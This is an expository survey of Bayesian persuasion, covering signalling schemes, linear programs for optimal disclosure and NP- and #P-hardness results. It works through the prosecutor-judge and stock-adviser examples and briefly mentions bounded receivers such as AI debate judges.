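# Persuasion with computationally bounded receivers and the complexity of finding the best signalling scheme

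## The persuasion game and three models of the receiver

In a persuasion game, a sender can learn something about the world that a receiver cannot. The sender decides what to reveal, and the receiver then chooses an action that matters to both. There are no payments, and the sender cannot change what the actions are worth, so the sender can influence the choice only by changing what the receiver believes. Economists apply the model to advertising, lobbying, financial disclosure and the courtroom. Computer scientists study how hard it is to work out the best thing to reveal.

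*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the version of the game that most later work starts from. It assumes a receiver who can draw exactly the right conclusion from any disclosure, however intricate, and then take the best possible action, without needing any time or effort. No person can do that in general, and as far as anyone knows no computer can either. Weakening different parts of this assumption changes who gains from the game, sometimes in the sender's favour.

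### The order of play

The sender first commits to a signalling scheme, a usually randomised rule that gives the probability $\pi(s \mid \omega)$ of sending signal $s$ in each state of the world $\omega$. Nature then draws the state from a prior distribution $\mu_0$ that both parties know, and the scheme generates a signal from that state. The receiver, who knows the scheme and sees the signal, updates the prior to a posterior and takes a best response, an action $a$ that maximises the expected value of the receiver's payoff $u(a, \omega)$ under that posterior. The sender's payoff is $v(a, \omega)$.

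People tend to object to the assumption of commitment, which means that the sender fixes the scheme before learning the state and cannot depart from it afterwards. Without commitment the game becomes cheap talk, where the receiver has to ask whether the sender would send this signal in this state. Dughmi (2017), in *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, a survey of the computer-science literature, defends the assumption on two grounds. A sender who plays the same game many times has a reputation to protect, and a company that automates its disclosures can publish the source code so that anyone can audit the output against it. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, mentions a third justification, which is that full commitment leads to the same outcomes as a game in which the sender publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides how much to reveal through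 messages the receiver can verify. Kamenica does not rely on this equivalence, since in most applications the real institution already resembles full commitment.

Signals in this model have no inherent meaning. The receiver interprets a signal only by knowing how often the scheme sends it in each state, so "guilty" and "blue" would work equally well as labels. This is harmless if the receiver reasons perfectly, but a serious problem otherwise.

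### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent and 0 otherwise. Both know the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must by law report the results in full.

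With no investigation the judge always acquits, since innocence is likelier. An investigation that reveals the whole truth gets a conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can do better by blurring the result. Suppose the investigation returns the signal $g$ for every guilty defendant and also for a fraction $q$ of the innocent ones, and the signal $i$ for everybody else. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the judge's posterior after $g$:

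$$\Pr(\text{guilty} \mid g) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}.$$

The judge is willing to convict if the probability of guilt given $g$ is at least one half, which holds when $q \le 3/7$. At $q = 3/7$, the signal $g$ occurs with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$. So the judge convicts 60 percent of the time, even though the judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent.

At that point the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, use the same example with a prior of one third, but their prosecutor stops just short of the threshold, which barely lowers the probability of conviction.

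The prosecutor has not tricked the judge, who knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it. A judge who follows this investigation is right about all of the 40 percent acquitted and half of the 60 percent convicted. That makes 70 percent of the verdicts correct, the same as if the judge always acquitted. A full investigation would have made every verdict correct, but the one the prosecutor chose gives the judge none of that gain in accuracy.

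The general form of Bayes' rule for a signal $s$ is

$$\mu_s(\omega) = \frac{\pi(s \mid \omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} \pi(s \mid \omega')\,\mu_0(\omega')}.$$

The denominator is the overall probability of the signal. In the example, the posterior probability of guilt is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that these posteriors average to $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, which is the prior. This holds for every scheme, so a perfect reasoner can expect to learn something but cannot expect her belief to rise or fall on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors Bayes plausible if it averages to the prior, and they prove that this is the only restriction on the sender. Given any Bayes-plausible list of posteriors $\mu_s$ with probabilities $\tau_s$, the scheme $\pi(s \mid \omega) = \mu_s(\omega)\,\tau_s / \mu_0(\omega)$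 produces it. For an innocent defendant and the signal $g$, this formula gives $0.5 \times 0.6 / 0.7$, the $3/7$ from before.

Bayes plausibility also explains why the conviction rate cannot exceed 60 percent. Every conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5. If convictions happen with probability $p$, the average posterior is at least $0.5p$, and it has to equal 0.3, so $p$ is at most 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general version of this argument uses the graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's posterior, which here steps from 0 to 1 at 0.5. The smallest concave function that lies on or above this graph, evaluated at the prior, gives the highest expected payoff that any scheme can achieve.

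They also prove that the sender loses nothing by restricting the signals to recommended actions, such as "convict" and "acquit", provided that the receiver does best to follow each recommendation. A scheme with that property is called persuasive, or obedient. Later work uses this result constantly, and the restriction allows a linear program to find the best scheme.

### What the receiver has to do

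The judge must know the scheme, use it to compute the posterior, and find the best action under that posterior. With two states and two verdicts, this takes one line of arithmetic. In larger problems, any one of these abilities can fail without the others failing.

When the judge doesn't know the signalling scheme, the prosecutor's success depends on whether the judge trusts the signal. A judge who has no idea how the investigation works might take $g$ at face value and always convict on it, in which case the prosecutor can get everybody convicted by arranging for the investigation always to produce $g$. A judge who is equally ignorant but suspicious acquits everybody.

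Computing the posterior is a separate difficulty. The denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over all states, and a case file with 100 yes-or-no facts has $2^{100}$ of them. Or suppose the state is a pair of large prime numbers and the scheme announces their product. Everybody understands this scheme, and a perfect Bayesian learns both primes from the signal. If factoring is hard, a receiver with an ordinary computer learns almost nothing usable from it. Small errors can also matter. A judge who misremembers the prior as 29 percent arrives at a posterior of about 48.8 percent after $g$ and acquits everyone, so the prosecutor's conviction rate falls from 60 percent to zero.

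Finally, a receiver can hold correct beliefs and still be unable to work out the best action. For example, a delivery firm may know every travel time in a country but have no method guaranteed to find the shortest tour through thousands of stops in a reasonable time.

An unbounded Bayesian receiver can perform any Bayesian update, however much computation it requires. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume such a receiver, as does much of the work on algorithms for persuasion. Dughmi and Xu, for example, look for a fast algorithm for the sender but place no limit on the receiver's computation. This asymmetry matters less than it seems to, because if the scheme is persuasive and the receiver has good reason to believe so, the receiver can simply follow its recommendations. A receiver who wants to check that the scheme is persuasive still has to do the calculation.

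Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, models the receiver differently, as a polynomial-time referee. This is an algorithm, usually one that can flip coins, whose running time stays below a fixed power of the length of its input. It receives messages from provers with far more computing power. In a refereed game, one prover argues that a statement is true and the other argues that it is false. The referee normally has no prior and follows a fixed public procedure of questions and checks. A good procedure reaches the right verdict with high probability on every input, whatever the dishonest prover says. The referee is therefore committed to a procedure while the provers can say anything, whereas in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model the sender commits to a rule for disclosing information.

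Another model of the receiver is the judge in proposals for AI debate, where a person or a weaker AI model decides between the arguments of stronger AI systems. Nobody can express this judge's limits as a bound on running time, because people get tired, lack background knowledge and are swayed by a confident tone, and a weaker model has faults of its own. Researchers therefore have to measure the judge's performance by counting correct verdicts in debate experiments, rather than by proving theorems.

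### The vocabulary of hard problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most some fixed power of the input's length in steps. Comparing every pair of items in a list takes polynomial time, and a list of 100 items requires 4,950 comparisons. Trying every subset of a list takes exponential time. The same 100 items have about $10^{30}$ subsets, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need about forty trillion years.

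Whether an algorithm for a persuasion problem is efficient depends on what counts as the input. For example, an adviser might recommend one of 20 stocks, each of which independently turns out low, moderate or high. The prior can be described in 20 short lines, but there are $3^{20}$ joint states, about 3.5 billion. An algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states can still be too slow to use, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of stocks.

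NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Mathematicians call such a group a clique. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The clique problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so, as Fortnow notes, a problem could be NP-hard even if practical software works well on the instances people care about.

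#P-hardness concerns counting. Suppose that Ann can do jobs 1 and 2, Bo can do jobs 2 and 3, and Cy can do jobs 1 and 3, and each job needs one person. There are two ways to staff all the jobs. For large numbers of workers a fast algorithm finds one valid assignment, if there is one, but counting all of them is another matter. The count is a quantity called the permanent of a table of zeros and ones, and Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Problems at least that hard are #P-hard. One of them is computing the sender's best achievable payoff when the receiver's options have independent but differently distributed values, as Dughmi and Xu proved.

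When an algorithm can't find the exact optimum, it may still come close. An additive approximation guarantees a payoff within a fixed amount of the optimum, and a multiplicative one guarantees a fixed fraction of it. For the prosecutor, whose optimum is 0.6, an additive error of 0.1 means a payoff of at least 0.5, and a multiplicative error of 10 percent means at least 0.54. If the optimum were only 0.05, the same additive error would guarantee nothing, while the multiplicative one would still guarantee 0.045.

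Computational indistinguishability is the idea that applies most directly to limited receivers. Two probability distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test gives nearly the same results on samples from either, with a gap that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. For example, a program that stretches 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings. An unbounded reasoner can therefore tell its output from true coin flips almost without error, by checking whether any starting value produces the string. But if the program is a good pseudorandom generator, no fast test can do appreciably better than guessing. A signal built this way would be decisive for Kamenica and Gentzkow's unbounded receiver but would give a polynomial-time receiver almost no usable information.

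### Which hardness assumptions still stand

Most proofs that a problem is hard rely on unproven assumptions. Nobody has the tools to prove strong limits on what fast algorithms can do in general, so theorists assume that certain well-studied problems are hard and derive the rest. One exception is Dughmi and Xu's limit for a sender who can only draw samples from the prior, which needs no such assumption because the samples don't contain enough information. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow admitted that some of these assumptions were quite strong, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. One of the assumptions named there was disproved ten years later, so it is worth reviewing where they stand in December 2026.

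It is still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In a December 3 post, Fortnow calls this the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ and does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine".

According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the corresponding question for counting, whether #P functions have polynomial-time algorithms of any kind, is also still open. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proof shows that no polynomial-size sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. It does not settle the counting question, so it does not change what NP-hardness and #P-hardness results in persuasion imply.

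The planted clique conjecture is a bolder assumption. Suppose someone builds a random graph on $n$ nodes by flipping a coin for each pair to decide whether to join them, and may then pick $k$ nodes at random and join them all to each other, forming a clique. The conjecture is that no fast algorithm can reliably tell whether a clique has been added when $k$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$. With a million nodes, that threshold is 1,000. A clique of 300 is well below it but far larger than any that arises by chance, so an unbounded searcher would spot it. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no polynomial-time algorithm below the threshold, and cites proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail there. These proofs are good evidence, but they cover only those families. *Using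 the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) still treats it as a conjecture, in a form that allows algorithms a success gap of up to one third between graphs with and without an added clique. A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the conjecture, because it concerns typical graphs and not the worst ones.

The exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, is false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions like "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$". According to ETH, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$. In late October 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm, whose running time Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives, up to polynomial factors, as

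$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation of ETH within days of the first, found by an internal Claude model and formalised in the proof language Lean. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes a simpler argument that was known by the end of November. The strong exponential time hypothesis, which is on Fortnow's 2016 list, implies ETH, so it is also false.

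This affects persuasion directly, since some of the hardness results for signalling to several players assume ETH. Those results are no longer proved, but they may still be true, and Fortnow warns against treating them as refuted. Nothing has become easier in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The proofs may also be easy to repair. The exponent in the new bound is only slightly smaller than $n$, so the OpenAI algorithm does not contradict the weaker hypothesis that 3-SAT needs time $2^{n^{0.99}}$, and an argument that assumed ETH may still work under that hypothesis, with a somewhat weaker conclusion.

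## Computing the best scheme for a single receiver

We found the prosecutor's best conviction rate from a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. With more than a few states, this method is impractical because the belief has too many dimensions. We can instead use a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to constraints on other weighted sums and can be solved in polynomial time. The sender's problem fits this form because the sender never needs any signals except recommended actions.

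### Why recommendations are enough

Suppose an investigation can return 50 different reports, and the judge convicts after 20 of them. We can replace those 20 with a single signal, "convict". The judge then can't tell which of the 20 occurred, but convicting was a best response to each, so it is still a best response to a mixture of them. Merging the other 30 into "acquit" leaves two signals, with the same verdict in every case and the same payoffs for both sides. Economists call this kind of argument the revelation principle. It relies on the receiver best responding exactly, and can fail otherwise.

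The sender therefore only has to choose $\pi(a \mid \omega)$, the probability of recommending action $a$ in state $\omega$. The best choice solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{\omega}\mu_0(\omega)\sum_a \pi(a\mid\omega)\,v(a,\omega)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{\omega}\mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(a\mid\omega)\,\bigl[u(a,\omega)-u(a',\omega)\bigr]\ \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } a,a',\\
& \sum_a \pi(a\mid\omega)=1 \ \text{ for all } \omega,\qquad \pi(a\mid\omega)\ge 0.
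\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the sender's expected payoff. The line below it is the obedience constraint, which requires that a receiver told to take $a$ cannot expect to gain by switching to $a'$. This constraint is linear because the denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for $a$ and $a'$ and cancels.

For the prosecutor, let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of recommending conviction for a guilty and an innocent defendant. The program maximises $0.3x + 0.7y$, and obedience to "convict" requires $0.3x \ge 0.7y$. The solution is $x = 1$ and $y = 3/7$, as before.

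With $N$ states and $n$ actions, there are $nN$ variables and $n(n-1)$ obedience constraints. This is a small problem if someone can list all the states. But if each action has one of $k$ payoff types, which determines the action's value to both sides, there are $k^n$ states and $nk^n$ variables. For the adviser with 20 stocks and three possible returns for each, that is about 70 billion variables.

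The interesting problems lie between two extremes that can be solved without a program. Dughmi notes that full disclosure is optimal when the sender's and receiver's payoffs are always equal, and that silence is optimal when the payoffs always sum to zero.

### An adviser with two stocks

Dughmi and Xu give an example with two stocks. Each stock is independently low, moderate or high with equal probability. An investor cares about short-term returns, which are 0 for a low stock, $1+\varepsilon$ for a moderate one and 2 for a high one, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for a moderate stock and 0 for the others.

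If the adviser discloses everything, the investor buys a high stock whenever there is one. The investor buys a moderate stock only when there is no high stock and at least one moderate one, which happens in three of the nine equally likely states, so the adviser's expected payoff is 1/3. If the adviser says nothing, the investor can do no better than pick at random, and the adviser's expected payoff is again 1/3.

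The best scheme recommends the moderate stock if there is exactly one, and otherwise recommends each stock with equal probability. An investor who obeys gets a moderate stock whenever one exists, which happens with probability $1 - (2/3)^2 = 5/9$. No scheme can do better, because neither stock is moderate in the remaining $4/9$ of cases.

The investor does slightly better by following the recommendation than by choosing the other stock. With probability 5/9 the recommended stock is moderate and returns $1+\varepsilon$. Otherwise it is equally likely to be low or high and returns 1 on average. Its expected return is therefore $1 + 5\varepsilon/9$, while the other stock's is $1 + \varepsilon/9$. The investor cannot pick out the high stocks because the adviser's recommendations do not distinguish them from the low ones.

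The gap between the schemes grows with the number of stocks. With 20 stocks, the corresponding scheme leads the investor to choose a moderate stock about 99.97 percent of the time, compared with about 0.03 percent under full disclosure.

### Identical actions and the auction analogy

In the stock example the best scheme is easy to guess, but usually it isn't. Dughmi and Xu show that whether an algorithm can find it without listing the $k^n$ states depends on what the sender knows about the prior.

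The most favourable case is the one in the example, where the actions' types are independent draws from the same distribution. Let $q_j$ be the probability of type $j$. Relabelling the actions changes nothing in such a problem, so averaging an optimal scheme over all relabellings gives another optimal scheme, one that treats every action alike. Two short lists of numbers then summarise it. Let $x_j$ be the probability that the scheme recommends a particular action and that action has type $j$. Let $y_j$ be the probability that the scheme recommends that action while some other particular action has type $j$. These satisfy $x_j + (n-1)y_j = q_j$, and all the obedience constraints collapse into one,

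$$\sum_j u_j x_j \ \ge\ \sum_j u_j y_j,$$

where $u_j$ is the receiver's payoff from type $j$.

This leaves $2k$ variables, but not every list $x$ corresponds to a real scheme. In the stock example, a careless program might set the probability of recommending a moderate stock to 2/3, when a moderate stock exists only 5/9 of the time. Auction theorists had already solved the same problem. Treat each action as a bidder for a single item, the action's type as the bidder's type, and a recommendation as a sale to that bidder. Then $x_j/q_j$ is the chance that a bidder of type $j$ wins. Border's theorem, from 1991, states which winning chances an auction can produce. For every set $T$ of types, the winner's type can lie in $T$ no more often than somebody of such a type turns up:

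$$n\sum_{j\in T} x_j \ \le\ 1-\Bigl(1-\sum_{j\in T}q_j\Bigr)^{n}.$$

With two stocks and $T$ containing only the moderate type, the right-hand side is 5/9. There are $2^k$ such conditions, but a fast procedure can find a violated one if it exists, which is all that the ellipsoid method, an algorithm for linear programs, requires. Dughmi and Xu obtain an exactly optimal and exactly obedient scheme in time polynomial in $n$ and $k$.

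They also give a much simpler scheme, which solves the small program without Border's conditions and then labels each action HIGH or LOW independently, with probability $x_j/q_j$ of HIGH for an action of type $j$. Each action gets HIGH with probability $1/n$, so at least one does with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$, which is more than $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent. When payoffs are nonnegative, the scheme achieves at least that fraction of the optimum.

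For the two stocks, one solution labels every moderate stock HIGH and any other stock HIGH with probability 1/4. The investor then buys a moderate stock half the time, which is 90 percent of the best possible probability, 5/9. Each label depends on only one stock, so advisers who each know about a single stock could run the scheme without communicating.

The auction argument requires independent types, but symmetry matters more than independence. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives polynomial-time algorithms for several kinds of prior that stay the same when the actions are swapped. In one example, a shop and its customer both know the products' values, but the products appear in random order, so a customer who learns about one product also learns something about the rest.

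### Different actions, and the gap between a value and a signal

If the 20 stocks are still independent but each has its own distribution, the same method fails, even though Border's theorem also covers auctions with different bidders. The obedience constraints now compare the recommended stock with each of the others individually, and a list of winning chances lacks the information needed to check them. Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the sender's optimal expected payoff is #P-hard in this case.

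Dughmi and Xu's proof starts from a quantity that Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden had shown to be #P-hard to compute: the average absolute value of the sum of $n$ given numbers, taken over all $2^n$ ways of assigning them signs. They translate this into persuasion problems with one safe action and $n$ risky ones, in which the receiver loses whatever the sender gains from a risky action. The sender then has no reason to help the receiver tell the risky actions apart, so two signals are enough, one for the safe action and one for a risky one. The optimal payoff determines whether a scheme with given two-signal statistics exists, and a fast algorithm for deciding this could also be used to compute the average.

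The theorem is about the exact value of the best scheme. Once the adviser learns the state of the market, the adviser only needs to draw one recommendation with the right probabilities, and a fast algorithm might do this without computing the scheme's value. Such an algorithm would not contradict the theorem, because running it many times would only estimate that value.

Dughmi points to a precedent in auctions where the seller's optimal revenue is #P-hard to compute, but Roger Myerson's optimal auction is easy to run on any given set of bids. It adjusts each bid by a formula that depends on that bidder's distribution, then sells to the highest adjusted bid. Nobody had found a similarly simple rule for persuasion when Dughmi listed the question as open in 2017, not even for identical actions, where the fast algorithm has to compute all the probabilities $x_j$ first.

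An adviser who will settle for a constant fraction of the optimum has another option when the stock with the best expected return for the investor has a guaranteed return, like a government bond. For such problems, Gradwohl and colleagues find obedient schemes in polynomial time that come arbitrarily close to the same $1 - 1/e$ fraction when many signals are available.

### When the sender can only sample the prior

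The actions' payoffs may also depend on one another in ways that nobody can write down compactly. The sender might have only a simulator or a large archive of past cases from which to draw random states. Dughmi and Xu give an algorithm for this situation that works with any prior, provided the payoffs lie between $-1$ and 1:

1. Observe the true state.
2. Draw a large number of other states from the prior and insert the true one at a random place in the list.
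3. Solve the linear program as if the list were the whole prior, but allow each recommendation to fall short of the receiver's best action by up to $\varepsilon$.
4. Send the recommendation that the solution gives for the true state.

The true state is a draw from the prior, so nothing distinguishes it from the others on the list. A scheme that is nearly obedient on the list is therefore nearly obedient for the real prior. The sender's expected payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the payoff from the best exactly obedient scheme, and the running time is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The algorithm produces signals on demand without writing down the full scheme, which shows that sampling a good signal can be feasible even when describing the scheme is not.

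With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the proof of the guarantee uses about 45 million samples, though fewer might be enough in practice. The guarantee also assumes that the receiver will accept a loss of $\varepsilon$. A receiver who insists on the exact best response may ignore a recommendation that is only nearly obedient, as the judge did after putting the probability of guilt at 48.8 percent.

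The sender can't avoid this by requiring exact obedience. Suppose a broker wants a client to buy a certain bond. By buying, the client loses half a millionth of a unit in the ordinary state and gains a whole unit in a rare state that has probability one in a million. Buying is worthwhile on average, so a broker who knows the prior can recommend it every time. But a broker who knows the prior only through a thousand samples will almost certainly see only ordinary states, and can't rule out a prior under which the rare state never happens and the client should never buy. A method that is exactly obedient under every prior can therefore almost never recommend buying, and the broker earns almost nothing. If the client is allowed to lose up to a millionth of a unit, the broker can recommend buying every time.

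Dughmi and Xu prove the general version. For any number of samples K and any fixed level of suboptimality, there is a prior with two states and two actions on which every exactly obedient method needs more than K samples to reach that level. Relaxing only obedience does not help either. With three states and three actions, a method that must be exactly optimal can need unlimited samples in some states, even if it may violate obedience by almost a quarter of a unit. Their proofs use pairs of priors that are nearly impossible to tell apart by sampling but require different recommendations.

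### An unknown receiver type

So far the difficulty has come from having too many states to list. Other changes make the problem hard even when the list is short, mostly by interfering with the merging of signals into recommendations. The single-receiver hardness theorems in the rest of this section all prove NP-hardness, so they assume nothing stronger than P ≠ NP. They also leave less room for a sender who only wants to sample signals, because with a short list of states, running a sampler repeatedly would give a good estimate of the scheme's value, and these theorems rule out even approximate answers.

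The standard model assumes the sender knows the receiver's payoffs. Suppose instead that the receiver has one of $m$ types, each with its own payoffs, and the sender knows only how likely each type is. The same signal may lead a cautious investor to buy bonds and a bold one to buy shares. The sender can merge two signals only if every type responds the same way to both. With $n$ actions, there are $n^m$ possible combinations of responses, which is ten billion for ten types and ten actions.

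*Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (2021) proves that guaranteeing any constant fraction of the optimum is NP-hard even if the receiver has only two actions. It cites a 2020 proof that additive approximation is NP-hard when the receiver has three actions.

The sender can avoid this problem by asking the receiver for its type. In *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022) add a step before the sender sees the state, in which the sender publishes a menu with one signalling scheme for each type and the receiver reports a type. The sender then uses the corresponding scheme. Each scheme only needs to recommend actions, because it is meant for one type.

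The receiver must have a reason to report honestly. If $\pi_t$ is the scheme for type $t$ and $u_t$ is that type's payoff, the menu has to satisfy

$$\sum_a\sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\,\pi_t(a\mid\omega)\,u_t(a,\omega)\ \ge\ \sum_a\max_{a'}\sum_\omega\mu_0(\omega)\,\pi_{t'}(a\mid\omega)\,u_t(a',\omega)$$

for every other type $t'$. The maximum is there because a bold investor who pretends to be cautious can still ignore the cautious advice and buy whatever looks best given what it reveals. Even with these constraints, a linear program of polynomial size finds the best menu.

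The sender also does at least as well with a menu as without one, since the menu can always offer every type the same scheme. The game with a menu is easier to solve, even though it adds a move and another way to lie. But it assumes that the receiver can work out which scheme on the menu is best, which is a demanding assumption for a receiver with limited computing power.

Learning about the receiver from experience does not remove the difficulty in the same way. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the receiver has private information, and the algorithm that computes a scheme after learning takes time exponential in the number of states times the number of private signals.

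### Too few signals

The scheme given by the revelation principle may need a separate signal for every action. A university that issues only pass and fail grades, or a label with room for three stars, can't provide that many. The sender must then choose which actions to recommend, and the number of possible selections grows quickly. Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2016), in *Persuasion with Limited Communication*, prove that when the number of signals is limited, finding a scheme within any constant factor of the optimum is NP-hard. Even with the best scheme, a sender with $M$ signals and $N$ states may get only a share of order $M/N$ of what unlimited signals would achieve.

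Limiting the number of signals can do great harm even when the best scheme under the limit is easy to compute, as in pricing. A seller sets a price for one item, and a market designer who knows each buyer's value sends the seller a signal about it. If the designer wants to maximise the seller's revenue, being limited to a few signals can reduce that revenue greatly, but the best scheme is still easy to compute. It sorts buyers by value into $M$ consecutive bands, one for each signal, and a simple algorithm finds the cut-offs.

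If the designer instead wants to maximise the total gains from trade, a number of signals proportional to $\log N$ is enough to achieve any fixed fraction of the maximum, such as 99 percent. But the best scheme can look odd. Dughmi and colleagues give an example with buyers who value the item at 1, 2, 3 or 4, in proportions 2, 1, 2 and 7 out of 12. With no information, the seller charges 4 and turns away five buyers in twelve. With two signals, the designer can get every buyer served. The first group contains the buyers who value the item at 1 or 2 and one of the seven who value it at 4. The second contains those who value it at 3 and the other six who value it at 4. The seller can then do no better than charge 1 to the first group and 3 to the second. No fast exact algorithm is known for this goal, and no proof of hardness is known. Dughmi and colleagues give an approximation algorithm that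 guarantees a fraction $\frac{M-1}{M}(1-1/e)$ of the best welfare that $M$ signals can give.

Symmetry also helps when the sender has only $M$ signals. Gradwohl and colleagues can find the best scheme in the same symmetric problems that they can solve with unlimited signals. They show that the sender gets at least a fraction $M/n$ of the unlimited optimum, where $n$ is the number of actions, and that no better general guarantee is possible.

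### Signals that have to be evidence

In persuasion with evidence, each state has its own set of available signals, and the sender can hold evidence back but cannot forge it. For example, a job applicant cannot show a degree certificate without having the degree. The receiver either accepts or rejects, and the sender always wants acceptance.

This restriction makes the sender's problem harder than any of the others discussed so far. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2024) proves that with $N$ states it is NP-hard to get within a factor of $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the optimum for any $\varepsilon > 0$, even if each state has at most two available signals. Trying each signal in turn as the only one that leads to acceptance already gets within a factor of $2N$. No polynomial-time algorithm can do much better in the worst case unless P equals NP.

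The certificate and the reference letter may each lead to acceptance, but they cannot be merged into one signal that requires both, because an applicant who has only one of them could not send it. The hard part is deciding which documents the receiver should accept, since 30 kinds of document give about a billion possible lists. Once the list is fixed, a small linear program finds the best scheme.

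Letting the sender stay silent avoids this difficulty. Suppose silence is possible in every state. If it leads to acceptance, the sender can replace every other accepted signal with silence. If it leads to rejection, the sender can replace every other rejected signal with silence. Hoefer and colleagues solve one linear program for each of these two cases. The argument depends on the receiver having only two actions.

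When the receiver commits by announcing in advance which evidence will persuade it to accept, it can get at least half of the best possible accuracy by always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is right more often. Hoefer and colleagues show that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above half is NP-hard, with or without the option of silence.

### No commitment

The remaining change removes the sender's commitment, which turns the game into cheap talk. The solution is now an equilibrium in which the receiver best responds to each signal, as before, and the sender cannot gain in any state by switching to another signal in use.

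The babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's message carries no information and the receiver ignores it, is always easy to find. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding the sender's best equilibrium is NP-hard, even approximately. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives the sender more than babbling. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the approximation result covers only errors of up to 1/113,792, which leaves open whether a fast algorithm could always come within, say, 0.01 of the sender's best payoff.

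Their example shows what the sender loses. There are two equally likely states and four actions, with these payoffs:

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, state 0 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Sender, state 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Receiver, state 0 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −5 |
| Receiver, state 1 | −5 | −2 | 2 | 3 |

With commitment, the sender uses two signals that move the receiver's probability of state 1 to 1/4 or 3/4. At 1/4 the receiver is indifferent between $a_1$ and $a_2$ and takes $a_2$, which the sender prefers. At 3/4 the receiver similarly takes $a_3$. The sender's expected payoff is 1 after either signal.

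Without commitment, this scheme fails. In state 0 the sender gets 2 from the first signal and −2 from the second, so the sender would always send the first, and the signals would no longer carry the same information. The receiver can prevent this by tossing a coin between $a_1$ and $a_2$ after the first signal and between $a_3$ and $a_4$ after the second. Both signals then give the sender 1/2 in either state, so the sender has no reason to switch. This is the sender's best equilibrium, and it gives the sender half the payoff available with commitment.

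The general problem is hard because the sender must send only the best signals for each state and, together with this, only signals already in use count as alternatives. Babichenko and colleagues note that a linear program could handle either requirement alone. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of states, and an algorithm for two actions whose running time grows in proportion to the number of states. They leave the case of three actions open.

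With two actions, the best equilibrium is either babbling or one in which the sender recommends the action they prefer in the current state. The prosecutor prefers conviction in every state, so a prosecutor without commitment can only babble. The judge then acquits everybody, and the conviction rate is zero instead of 60 percent.

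## Why signalling to several players is harder

A single receiver only has to compare the available actions, but when several players receive information, each player's best action can depend on what the others do. The sender then has to predict an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Equilibria are hard to compute in many games, so a proof that signalling is hard might reflect only that difficulty. To rule this out, theorists study two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Choosing the best signal is hard in these games even though a linear program finds an equilibrium quickly.

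### A game on a graph with hidden cliques

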